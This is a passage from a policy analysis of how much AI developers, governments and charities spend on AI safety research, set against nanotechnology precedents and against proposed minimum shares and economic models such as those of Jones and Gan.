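The highest figure is more than five times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from definitions, since Maynard's broader count of his own inventory almost exactly matches the government's $37.7 million. The share that went to safety research in the strict sense was probably between 1.5% and 2.2%. The 1.5% estimate includes projects the government missed, and the 2.2% estimate comes from auditors who had no stake in the argument.

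Four years later, GAO (2012) found that the problem had continued. It was unclear whether 18% of the 2010 projects GAO reviewed were mainly about risk, almost the same share as in 2006. GAO also found that agencies did not always report comparable data. The White House science office and the seven agencies involved neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations.

Even so, the growth in safety research was probably real and not a result of mislabelling. If 18% of the money for 2010 was also doubtful, the corrected share still rose from 2.2% in 2006 to about 3.9% in 2010.

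### The proposals for a 10% minimum

People who wanted more safety research first asked for a fixed amount. In 2005 Richard Denison of Environmental Defense, a campaign group, proposed at least $100 million a year. In 2006 Maynard called for $100 million over two years. At the launch of his report, he opened a jar of powder containing nanoparticles, asked the audience whether it was safe to breathe in, and said he didn't know (Physics Today, 2006).

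By April 2008 Maynard wanted at least 10% of federal nanotechnology research money to go to research on risks. At least $50 million a year of this would fund research that regulators and companies needed urgently, such as how to measure workers' exposure. The rest would fund more open-ended research.

Maynard had based the $50 million on a list of urgent research needs. He gave no similar calculation for the 10%, which would have come to $155 million in 2008, more than twice what the government reported spending. The argument for a percentage was that safety research would keep pace as nanotechnology grew, but nobody had shown that the larger sum was the right one.

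The draft bill before the House committee also included a 10% minimum. The House passed a version of the bill in 2008 by 407 votes to 6, and a very similar one in February 2009, but the Senate acted on neither. Supporters added the proposals to a larger bill in 2010, but Congress removed them before passing it. Further attempts in 2014 and 2015 also failed, according to the Congressional Research Service. No minimum share for nanotechnology safety became law, and the reported share stayed below 10% in every year in the table.

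A minimum would also have been hard to apply. NIH could set aside 5% for ethics because one office controlled its genome budget, but nobody controlled the nanotechnology budget. David Rejeski, who ran the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, compared the government's risk research to "a ship without a captain" in the project's *Federal Research Plan to Determine Nanotech Risks Fails to Deliver*. In December 2008 a National Research Council committee found serious shortfalls in the government's strategy for this research, according to *Panel blasts federal nanotech risk research strategy* (2008).

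In the 2011 budget, the Departments of Energy and Defense had 42% of the initiative's money and reported $1 million of safety research between them. Four health and safety agencies spent their whole nanotechnology budgets on safety, but together had only 2% of the total. Raising safety's share to 10% would have required another $97 million. To provide it, the large departments would have had to start research outside their usual work, or Congress would have had to move their money to other agencies. Maynard recognised this problem and wanted a coordinator with the power to arrange such transfers.

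### How agencies could have met a minimum

If Congress had applied the genome project's 5% rule to nanotechnology in 2006, agencies would have had to spend $68 million on safety research. The government attributed that same amount to its 246 projects, so the agencies could have met the minimum without starting any new ones. However, by Maynard's strict count of the same list, only 0.9% of the money went to research on risk.

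The FAA's 70% rule for safety research had the same weakness. The genome project was less exposed to relabelling. NIH ran the project's ethics research as a separate programme with its own grants, so a laboratory could not easily claim that ordinary DNA sequencing was ethics research.

A minimum can still prevent deep cuts. A 5% minimum would have required about $72 million for safety in the 2026 request, almost five times what it contained. Officials might have relabelled other work to fill part of the gap, but NIOSH would have had a stronger case for keeping its programme.

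Relabelling is easier to detect when agencies publish each project's purpose and cost. Maynard wanted the government to do this, and the 2008 bill would have required a public database. Without such a database, it is hard to enforce a minimum share for safety, including the minimums that people now propose for AI.

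## What is spent on AI safety now

To judge a proposed minimum for AI safety spending, we need to know what share safety gets today. No public body collects that figure. The available evidence is one company's estimate of how it uses its compute, a columnist's count of staff, some counts of published papers, and a few figures for government and charitable funding. The resulting shares range from well under 1% to about 8%, mostly because they measure different things.

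### Anthropic's compute figure

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. This is the best single figure because it comes from a developer with access to its own records and measures the largest cost of building AI. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute is also among the easiest inputs to verify.

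Anthropic used a narrow definition of safety work. According to IT之家, it left out work that advances both safety and capability, and the compute for safety classifiers, which are models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Both choices lower the 6% figure, which Anthropic calls conservative. Anthropic would have looked better if it had included them, so leaving them out is a reason to trust the 6% as a lower estimate.

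Excluding work that serves both purposes could greatly reduce the share. If that work used another 10% of R&D compute, for example, counting all of it would raise the share from 6% to 16%. The classifiers are harder to add because they run whenever customers use the product, so most of their compute probably falls outside R&D. Adding them to the safety total would require adding the compute for serving customers to the denominator too, which could well lower the share.

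News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 took it to be safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes took it to be the share of all R&D compute that goes to such research, in which case it would not measure spending on safety. The two reports agree on the 6%, so that is the figure to use.

In the same month as the estimate, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI risks, as well as advocating regulation. This is compatible with 6% of compute, because policy work and public reports need staff but hardly any chips. However, readers of the essay could easily imagine a larger number than the one Anthropic measured.

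Amodei also argues that spending on prevention is not enough and that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so safety work can keep up. This would raise the safety share without any extra safety work. If Anthropic used 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for other research, then halved the other research, safety's share would rise from 6% to 11%. Anthropic says it expects its figures would shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

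No other leading developer appears to have published a comparable figure. Anthropic described its methods in detail so that others could use them, but IT之家 notes that comparing companies would still require a common method and independent checks.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI had promised a much larger share three years earlier. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this effort.

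The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, though people often remember it as 20% of all OpenAI's compute. That made it much smaller, because a period of very fast growth followed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year.

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its use each year. Over four years it uses 4,000 units. If it reserves a fifth of its first-year capacity for safety each year, safety gets 20 units a year, or 80 in all. That is 2% of the four-year total, and only 0.7% of the compute in the final year. If the pledge meant 20 units in total over the four years, the share would be 0.5%.

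OpenAI seems to have fallen short even of the smaller promise. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never given it close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

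Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's complaint supports them, and he was in a position to know. The report covers less than one of the four years, however, so it doesn't rule out that OpenAI later gave more compute to other safety work.

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the pledge, writing that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This version no longer tied the 20% to 2023, which would raise the commitment in the example above from 80 units to 800. But it also replaced one team's research with "safety efforts", which could include testing products before release, filtering customers' requests and training models to behave well. OpenAI could therefore have met the new pledge partly with work it was already doing.

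OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it provided under either version. Neither version set a yearly amount, defined what counted or gave outsiders the right to check.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check such claims. Each company would keep a database of everything it ran on its chips, recording the chip-hours, chip type, model, data and kind of work. It would sort the entries into capability work and other work, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen designed this to verify a slowdown, but the same records could show whether a company had kept a promise about safety.

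They do not think simple logging would be enough if companies had a strong reason to cheat. With stricter auditing, they believe the error could be kept to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, auditing could detect a large cut in capability work but could not measure safety's share, because the error could be as large as the share Anthropic reports.

### Staff

Staff counts avoid the problem that safety research uses little compute, but outsiders have to guess what people at a private company do. The best-known estimate comes from Olson's column of March 2026. According to Mentat, an unsigned website that summarises the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, two or three were at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the remaining 170 or so were at the other two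 companies.

Olson calls the estimate rough, and these details are second-hand, so the 3.4% deserves less weight than Anthropic's figure for compute. It is also hard to say who should be counted. The share would be lower if the count left out engineers on product teams who train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or security staff who protect the model from theft.

The share of staff is also lower because the 11,000 employees include people in sales, law and recruitment. If 4,000 of them worked on research and engineering, the same 373 people would make up 9% of that group. This may be why the share of staff is lower than Anthropic's 6% of compute, even though safety research usually needs less compute than other research. Olson's figure also covers companies that may put less effort into safety than Anthropic.

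Reorganisations make it difficult to track the number of safety staff over time. After OpenAI's Superalignment team closed, Miles Brundage, who led the company's team on readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. When a company closes a safety team, some members leave and others move to different teams. A count based on team names would treat both groups as lost, although those who stayed might still be doing the same work.

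Safety's share of staff can also fall because other departments grow. Mentat says that three days after Olson's column, news reports described OpenAI's plan to nearly double its staff during 2026. If OpenAI did that but kept its safety staff at 200, their share of its workforce would fall by almost half.

### Papers at the main conferences

Publications are the easiest evidence to collect because anyone can read them. Much of the research in machine learning, the field behind modern AI, first appears at three yearly conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Researchers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026 into four categories, based on their titles and abstracts. The categories were AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities.

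| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. This probably makes little difference to the share, because the three conferences accept similar proportions of safety papers.

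Between 2019 and 2026 the share grew 25-fold and the number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold, increases too large to be explained by how papers were classified. The 8.3% figure itself is less certain. The group counted only work on advanced AI and on models acting against people's intentions, and put research on false answers, explanations and fairness in other categories. A broader definition would raise the share. The conferences also include many papers on subjects other than the large models that worry safety researchers, such as methods for analysing medical images, so safety's share of papers about large models may be higher than 8.3%.

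Safety papers are concentrated in a few subjects. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Another 457 are about training models to behave as people intend, 298 about making them resist misleading or hostile inputs, and 286 about red-teaming. Only nine are about control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developer. But conference papers are a poor guide to such small fields, because safety researchers publish much of their work as reports, preprints and blog posts.

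A share of papers is also very different from a share of spending, because a paper can come from two students with a borrowed computer or from a company that spends millions of dollars on one experiment. The classification gives some idea of who paid for the work. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on the researchers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve had such a link, or 16%.

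That list is incomplete, and some acknowledgements are easy to miss, so the true proportion is higher. Even so, most of the growth seems to have come from people outside the specialised safety field. Many presumably work at universities, paid through ordinary salaries and research grants that nobody records as AI safety funding. Adding up the budgets of safety organisations would therefore miss a growing part of the research.

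### What the developers publish

In January 2026 another researcher tried to measure the safety share at individual companies from what they publish. The researcher used a language model to classify 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index as safety work or not, based on their titles. The researcher estimated that the safety share had risen over time at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic.

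The sample was missing some of Anthropic's research, which may partly explain a fall that surprised people who think of the company as the most safety-minded of the three. Anthropic puts many technical safety posts on a separate website. A reader listed 15 that appeared only there, a lot compared with the 86 in the sample. The researcher acknowledged that the apparent fall may also reflect more product posts on the main blog.

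Google DeepMind's share has a different problem. The company publishes a lot of scientific research, for example in biology, that has little to do with its leading AI models. Counting this work makes safety look like a small part of the total, even if it is a large part of the research on those models.

A more basic objection is that all three companies publish much of their safety research but keep most work on improving their leading models secret, since competitors could copy it. Suppose a company has 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects. If it publishes half of its safety projects and 5% of its capability projects, the public will see 50 safety papers and 45 capability papers. Safety will appear to get 53% of the effort when its real share is 10%.

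This bias also affects trends. A company that became more secretive about its capability research would seem to be moving toward safety even if its staff were doing the same work as before. Published work can show which safety problems a company studies, but it is very weak evidence of how the company divides its resources.

### Work that also improves the product

Every measure of AI safety spending has to decide how to count work that makes a model both safer and more useful. The most important example is training models to follow instructions. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At that point it may answer a question with more questions, or continue an insult with another insult. In a second stage, people pick the better answer from each pair they are shown, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answers they prefer.

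OpenAI tested this method on its GPT-3 model and published the results in 2022. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The trained models also made up facts less often and produced less toxic text when asked to be respectful. The method came from AI safety research and made chatbots such as ChatGPT possible.

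There is a good case for counting this training as safety work, because nobody can safely use a system that ignores what they ask, and the same techniques teach models to refuse to help with weapons. The case against is that developers would have paid for it anyway, because customers want models that follow instructions. An obedient model can also be more dangerous when someone with bad intentions uses it.

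One way to distinguish safety work from product development is to ask whether the company would have done the work if it cared only about sales. By this test, most training to follow instructions is product development, and training a model to refuse profitable but dangerous requests is safety work. The test is difficult to apply because a company that releases a harmful product may lose customers and face lawsuits. So even an entirely selfish company would do some safety work, just as drug companies would run many of their trials even if the law didn't require them.

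For the largest model in OpenAI's experiment, the second stage took less than 2% as much compute as the original training. That share greatly understates the stage's importance, because it changed the model's behaviour more than any other step. The compute figures also leave out the cost of having people write and compare answers.

Since then, developers have greatly expanded this later stage of training. They now use it to improve models' programming and mathematics as well as their behavior, sometimes in the same training run. Dividing the compute between the two purposes would require an arbitrary rule, such as counting the training examples of each kind.

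The same question applies less strongly to interpretability. Its main purpose is usually to detect dangerous reasoning or explain bad behaviour, but a developer who understands why a model fails can also make it perform better. With both kinds of work counted as safety, safety's share of all accepted conference papers from 2019 to 2026 is 4.2%. It falls to 3.4% without the papers on training models to behave as intended, and to 2.2% if interpretability is also excluded.

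Westover and Sheffield considered the simplest solution, classifying everything an AI company does as capability work. Nobody could cheat this rule by renaming projects. They prefer to exempt narrowly defined safety work, because companies under a limit on capability research could then use their spare compute for safety. They also suggest ignoring activities that need little compute, since these can't affect the limit much. That makes sense for slowing AI down, but it would leave out a lot of safety research, which often needs little compute.

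The low end of a range for the safety share would count only work whose main purpose is safety, as Anthropic's 6% does. The high end would also count other work with a substantial safety benefit. No developer appears to have published a high-end figure, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's range is 6% to 8% or 6% to 30%.

### Governments and charities

Public and charitable spending is much smaller than company spending but easier to trace. Several governments have set up institutes that do safety research and test companies' advanced AI models, so the institutes' budgets combine research with oversight. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, is probably the largest. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. Congress provided up to $10 million for the US institute in fiscal 2024.

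Charitable funding for AI safety comes mostly from a few rich donors. EA Crux Project, an unsigned online reference work, says that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have directed about $336 million to AI safety through Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It puts this at 12% of their giving, but also says they have given more than $4 billion since 2011, which would make the share about 8%. One of the figures is probably out of date.

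The same source puts the lifetime AI safety giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, at more than $150 million. He gave $51 million in 2024, of which 86%, about $44 million, went to AI safety. The fund through which he gives most of his money distributed $34.3 million in 2025. These sums are plausible but come from a weak source, and they shouldn't be added together because some cover a single year and others more than a decade.

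Charities still have a visible effect on research. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference safety papers, about ten times as many as any other charitable funder. A grant that pays a researcher's salary for a year can produce several papers, but the same money would buy very little time on a leading developer's chips.

### What the companies spend in dollars

Leading developers do not normally publish a safety budget. Anthropic had to disclose much more about its finances before selling shares to the public. It had filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But US accounting rules only require a company to report its total R&D spending, not how much of it went to safety, so even a complete set of accounts may not show what Anthropic spends on safety.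 The same would be true of OpenAI.

We can roughly estimate Anthropic's safety spending without a safety budget. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026, a period that includes the eight days that the 6% estimate covers. The 6% applies only to R&D compute, so we also need R&D's share of the total. Gan's figure of at least 73% includes everything except serving customers, which is more than research, so R&D might be between half and about 73% of the total.

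If so, Anthropic spent roughly $300 million to $440 million on compute for safety during the quarter, or $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion at a yearly rate. The estimate leaves out salaries and assumes that the eight days were typical and that a unit of compute cost the same for every purpose.

This estimate is large compared with all known spending by governments and charities. Even its low end is more than ten times the British institute's yearly funding. In one quarter, Anthropic may have spent about as much on safety compute as Moskovitz and Tuna have given to AI safety since 2011. A company can spend a small share of its budget on safety and still be one of the field's biggest funders, because its total budget is so large.

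Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at about 90 times that rate. Safety compute would also have had to grow about 90-fold to keep the same share. It is hard to find useful work for that much extra compute in three years, and harder to find enough people to direct it. Safety research could therefore have grown rapidly even if its share of compute fell.

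Including salaries would probably not change the total much. If each of the 373 people in Olson's count cost their employer $1 million a year, the four companies together would pay $373 million, well below the low estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute alone.

Comparisons between companies also depend on how they record sales through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the compute when customers use its models through such a provider. OpenAI did not pay for compute used in this way until 2026. Anthropic could therefore have reported a smaller share of compute spending going to safety than OpenAI, even if their safety programmes were identical.

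### Safety's share of all AI investment

Safety's share gets even smaller as the comparison widens from one company's research to the whole industry. If 50% to 73% of Anthropic's compute goes to R&D, then safety's 6% of R&D compute is about 3% to 4.4% of the company's total compute.

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five developers used the same share of their compute for safety as Anthropic, their safety work would use at most about 2% of the world's AI compute.

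A comparison with investment gives a similar result. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, mostly on data centres and equipment for AI. Anthropic's estimated safety compute would be 0.2–0.3% of that. If the other four developers each spent as much as Anthropic, the total would be $6 billion to $9 billion, or about 0.9–1.4%. This assumption is generous for xAI if it has only two or three people working on safety.

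| Divided by | Safety's share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D compute | 6% | Anthropic's own estimate for eight days in July 2026 |
| All Anthropic's compute | 3–4.4% | R&D takes half to 73% of compute |
| All AI compute in the world | At most about 2% | Five developers have under half of it, and all match Anthropic's share |
| Four technology companies' capital spending | 0.2–1.4% | At the low end only Anthropic's safety compute counts, and at the high end all five developers match it in dollars |

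Only the first row is a developer's own measurement. The last row is the roughest because it compares a single year's use of compute for safety with capital spending, which pays for buildings and chips that will last for years. It also leaves out salaries, charities and government institutes, but the known spending on these would add only about 0.1 percentage points.

The wider denominators show how small AI safety spending is within the whole industry, but they are less useful for judging a developer's priorities, because much of the investment pays for ordinary computing services. A data centre that helps a shop answer customers' emails needs some security and quality control, but not its own research programme on whether AI might escape human control.

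## Safety shares proposed for AI and the reasons given for them

People have proposed that AI developers spend anything from 5% to a third of their resources on safety. Some of these numbers come from expert judgement, one is based on nuclear power, and others are part of plans to slow AI down. Economists have also modelled how much spending would be worthwhile, but their results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

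### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

They argue that the main safety problems will probably not go away as models improve, and that developers can't solve them just by using more compute to train bigger models. For example, a more capable model may be better at producing false answers that convince the people checking them. They also cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and argue that preparing too early would do far less harm than being unprepared.

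These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't show why the share should be a third instead of 15% or a half. The only reason given for a third is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is a judgement about how important safety is relative to progress. Bengio and colleagues don't list the research they want and estimate its cost, which Maynard did for part of his nanotechnology proposal.

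The proposed one-third share covers reducing bias, reflecting the values of different populations, testing models for dangerous abilities and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute covers a much narrower range of work, so the company's share might be closer to a third if it counted the same work.

Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether technical research can solve these problems in time, but they argue that more research may well make progress because researchers have done little work on many of them. This is a strong argument for the first increases in safety spending, but a weaker one for the last increases needed to reach a third, because by then funders would presumably have paid for the most promising projects.

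### 25%, from nuclear power

ptd wants AI companies to commit 25% of their compute to safety, and takes the number from the middle of the 20–30% range for safety's share of a nuclear plant's capital cost. The commitment would apply once AI scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do, and the share would rise after that.

The score of 205 comes from comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl reactor accident at $700 billion. It puts the damage from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which may be the most harmful AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. If the danger doubles with every five points, AI could do as much damage as Chernobyl at a score of about 203 to 208. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. The assumption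 comes from a measure of how long a task models can complete, which may have little to do with how much damage they can cause.

Even if 20–30% were accurate for nuclear plants, it would be a poor guide to the share of compute that should go to AI safety. It covers protective equipment and procedures at a plant, such as containment and emergency cooling. The nearest equivalents in AI are the filters and monitors that run alongside a model. Compute set aside for safety would normally also be used for research, which a plant's capital cost does not include.

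Engineers and regulators decided what equipment a plant needed to survive certain accidents, and that equipment made up 20–30% of the plant's cost. Nobody chose that share in advance. A company that commits 25% of its compute to safety sets the amount first and then has to find uses for it.

The costs also fall at different times. If a plant cost $10 billion and ran for 40 years, a 25% safety share would be $2.5 billion, or about $63 million per year of operation. A developer that used $10 billion of compute a year would have to provide $2.5 billion for safety every year. The plant would have other safety costs once it opened, which the capital-cost figure doesn't include.

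ptd also has a practical argument. The post concedes that 25% is far too little for AI that is close to outperforming top human experts, but argues that companies might actually agree to it, and that an agreement would set a precedent for stricter limits. This is a better reason for a moderate number than the comparison with nuclear power, but it would support 20% or 30% equally well.

### Shares in plans to slow AI down

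In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, offers several tentative ideas for US regulation. One would require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

The main purpose of these minimums is to slow capability research. The AI Futures Project says the 70% minimum would do this on its own, and that the project added a safety minimum to balance feasibility and safety. It gives 25% as an example and does not estimate how much safety research the world needs.

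Companies would have to publish the code and results of this safety research, with limited exceptions. This rule is meant to stop them from using the safety allocation to improve their products, since they would fund the work alone but share the benefits with competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. Even with publication, the group assumes that the safety research would speed up AI progress as much as another 5% of compute for capabilities, on top of the 5% the plan allows.

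The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum safety share of about 5%, which it considers low enough to be acceptable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum to about 25% once the rules were producing safety progress without too much capability progress. This condition is the most defensible part of the plan, because it makes the timing of the increase depend on evidence about the research.

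The proposed shares have different denominators, so the table converts them on the assumption that R&D takes between half and 73% of a developer's compute, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic. A third of the R&D budget is taken to mean a third of R&D compute.

| Estimate or proposal | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for July 2026 | 6% | 3–4.4% |
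| AI Futures Project, starting minimum | 7–10% | 5% |
| Bengio and colleagues | 33% | 17–24% |
| ptd | 34–50% | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, later minimum | At least 83% | 25% |

The share in the last row is so high because the plan would also shrink the rest of the company's research. The starting minimum is only slightly above the share of its total compute that Anthropic now uses for safety, but Anthropic would have to publish much more of that work.

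*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a more modest first step for the AI Futures Project's programme. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute, and outside auditors would check the reports. Dean and Larsen give two invented examples of such reports. In the one without a slowdown, capability research takes 66% of compute. In the other, it takes 20% and customers get 51%, leaving at most 29% for safety research, filters and idle chips combined.

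Amodei's first essay on pacing gives reasons to slow down but proposes no safety share. He argues that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved much less, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. They don't include a minimum safety share. Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, doesn't set aside compute for safety research either.

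Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that careful management can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a company could spend any of the proposed shares on safety and still build something it can't control.

The AI Futures Project objects that fixed shares slow AI down mostly while it is still fairly weak. The group thinks extra time is more valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and can also help with safety research. It would prefer to limit the risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of catastrophe per month, and let each company choose how to stay below that limit. This would require outside assessors who can estimate such risks accurately and resist pressure from the companies.

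### Jones's model of national spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much a country should pay to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. In his model, people give up some consumption now to lower a one-time risk, and they should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if they consumed it.

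Let c be consumption, x spending on safety, δ(x) the risk and V the value of surviving. The value of one more dollar of consumption is u′(c), and δ′(x) is the change in risk from one more dollar of safety spending. At the best level of spending, u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives Jones's condition:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. Jones uses 180. If yearly consumption is about $56,000 per person, that comes to about $10 million, the value US regulators generally use for a life.

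For a low estimate, Jones uses an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. This gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which makes the share s 1.77%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | s / (1 − s) | Share of income (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Risk of 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.18% | 0.2% |
| Risk of 5% | 9% | 8.3% |
| Effectiveness of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 0.18% | 0.2% |
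| Effectiveness of 0.05 | 9% | 8.3% |
| Value of life of 90 instead of 180 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Value of life of 270 | 2.7% | 2.6% |

The size of the risk and the effectiveness of safety spending matter most because they are the most uncertain. The 5% risk is the median answer in a survey of experts that Jones cites, and nobody has measured how effective the spending is.

These are shares of national income, so they can't be compared with a share of an AI company's budget. In the United States, 1.8% of national income is about $550 billion a year, not far below the $650 billion of capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026. Jones considers $100 billion, a third of 1% of national income, easy to justify. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), he said the best amount was probably at least 1%, or more than $310 billion.

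The simple calculation treats effectiveness as a constant, which means that the first dollars reduce the risk enormously and it is always worth spending something. Jones's fuller model is more realistic, because some of the risk remains however much people spend, and each extra dollar removes less of the avoidable part. In his main example, the risk is 1% and half of it is avoidable. Spending a year's national income would remove half of the avoidable part, leaving a risk of 0.75%.

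In Jones's rule of thumb for this model, people would pay up to 60% of a year's income to remove the avoidable risk, and he subtracts 20 percentage points because the spending is only partly effective, which leaves 40%. If the risk is 0.5%, they would pay up to 30%, which leaves 10%. The exact answer is 8.3%, and the rule overstates the share by more when the share is large. If the risk is below about a third of 1%, the best amount to spend is zero. Fairly small disagreements about the risk can therefore change the best amount from a huge share of income to nothing.

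To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. When the risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the best share averaged 8.1% of national income. The best share was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. When the risk ranged up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and 13% of runs still gave zero. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that the country should spend at least 1%.

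Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its national income to fight a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. This shows that a country will make large sacrifices to prevent deaths, but 4% may not have been the right amount.

Another objection is that Jones values a life at $10 million, while some charities save one for about $5,000. A reader raised it in reply to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), which summarised Jones's argument on an online forum. The objection doesn't show that Jones's value is wrong, because the $10 million is what people would pay to avoid a death, while the $5,000 is what it costs to prevent one. But a government that cared equally about everyone could save many more lives by spending some of the money elsewhere. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones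 counts only Americans because US officials usually do.

The title of that post claims that AI safety needs more than a thousand times its present funding. The post compares Jones's figures with an estimate of just over $100 million for worldwide spending in 2024. That estimate can't include much spending by AI companies, because Anthropic alone probably spends $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year on compute for safety. Still, 1% of US national income is about 170 to 260 times what Anthropic probably spends.

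Even if Jones is right about what society should spend, a company has little reason to spend that much by itself. It would pay the full cost and receive only a small part of the benefit, and its competitors could overtake it. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Gan's model of one developer

Gan models a single company and gives the results as shares of its compute. In the original split, half of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. With the original split, this period lasts 18 months in the model, and there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during it.

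Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later month less dangerous. With the original split, about eight months of learning halves the danger. Extra compute for safety has diminishing returns. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from watching the company's models in use, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

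Gan considers a regulator that wants to make catastrophe less likely but limits what customers can lose. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Because compute used for services has diminishing returns, they can give up about 22% of their compute before reaching that limit. Moving this compute to safety raises safety's share by about 10 percentage points, to 14.8%, and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

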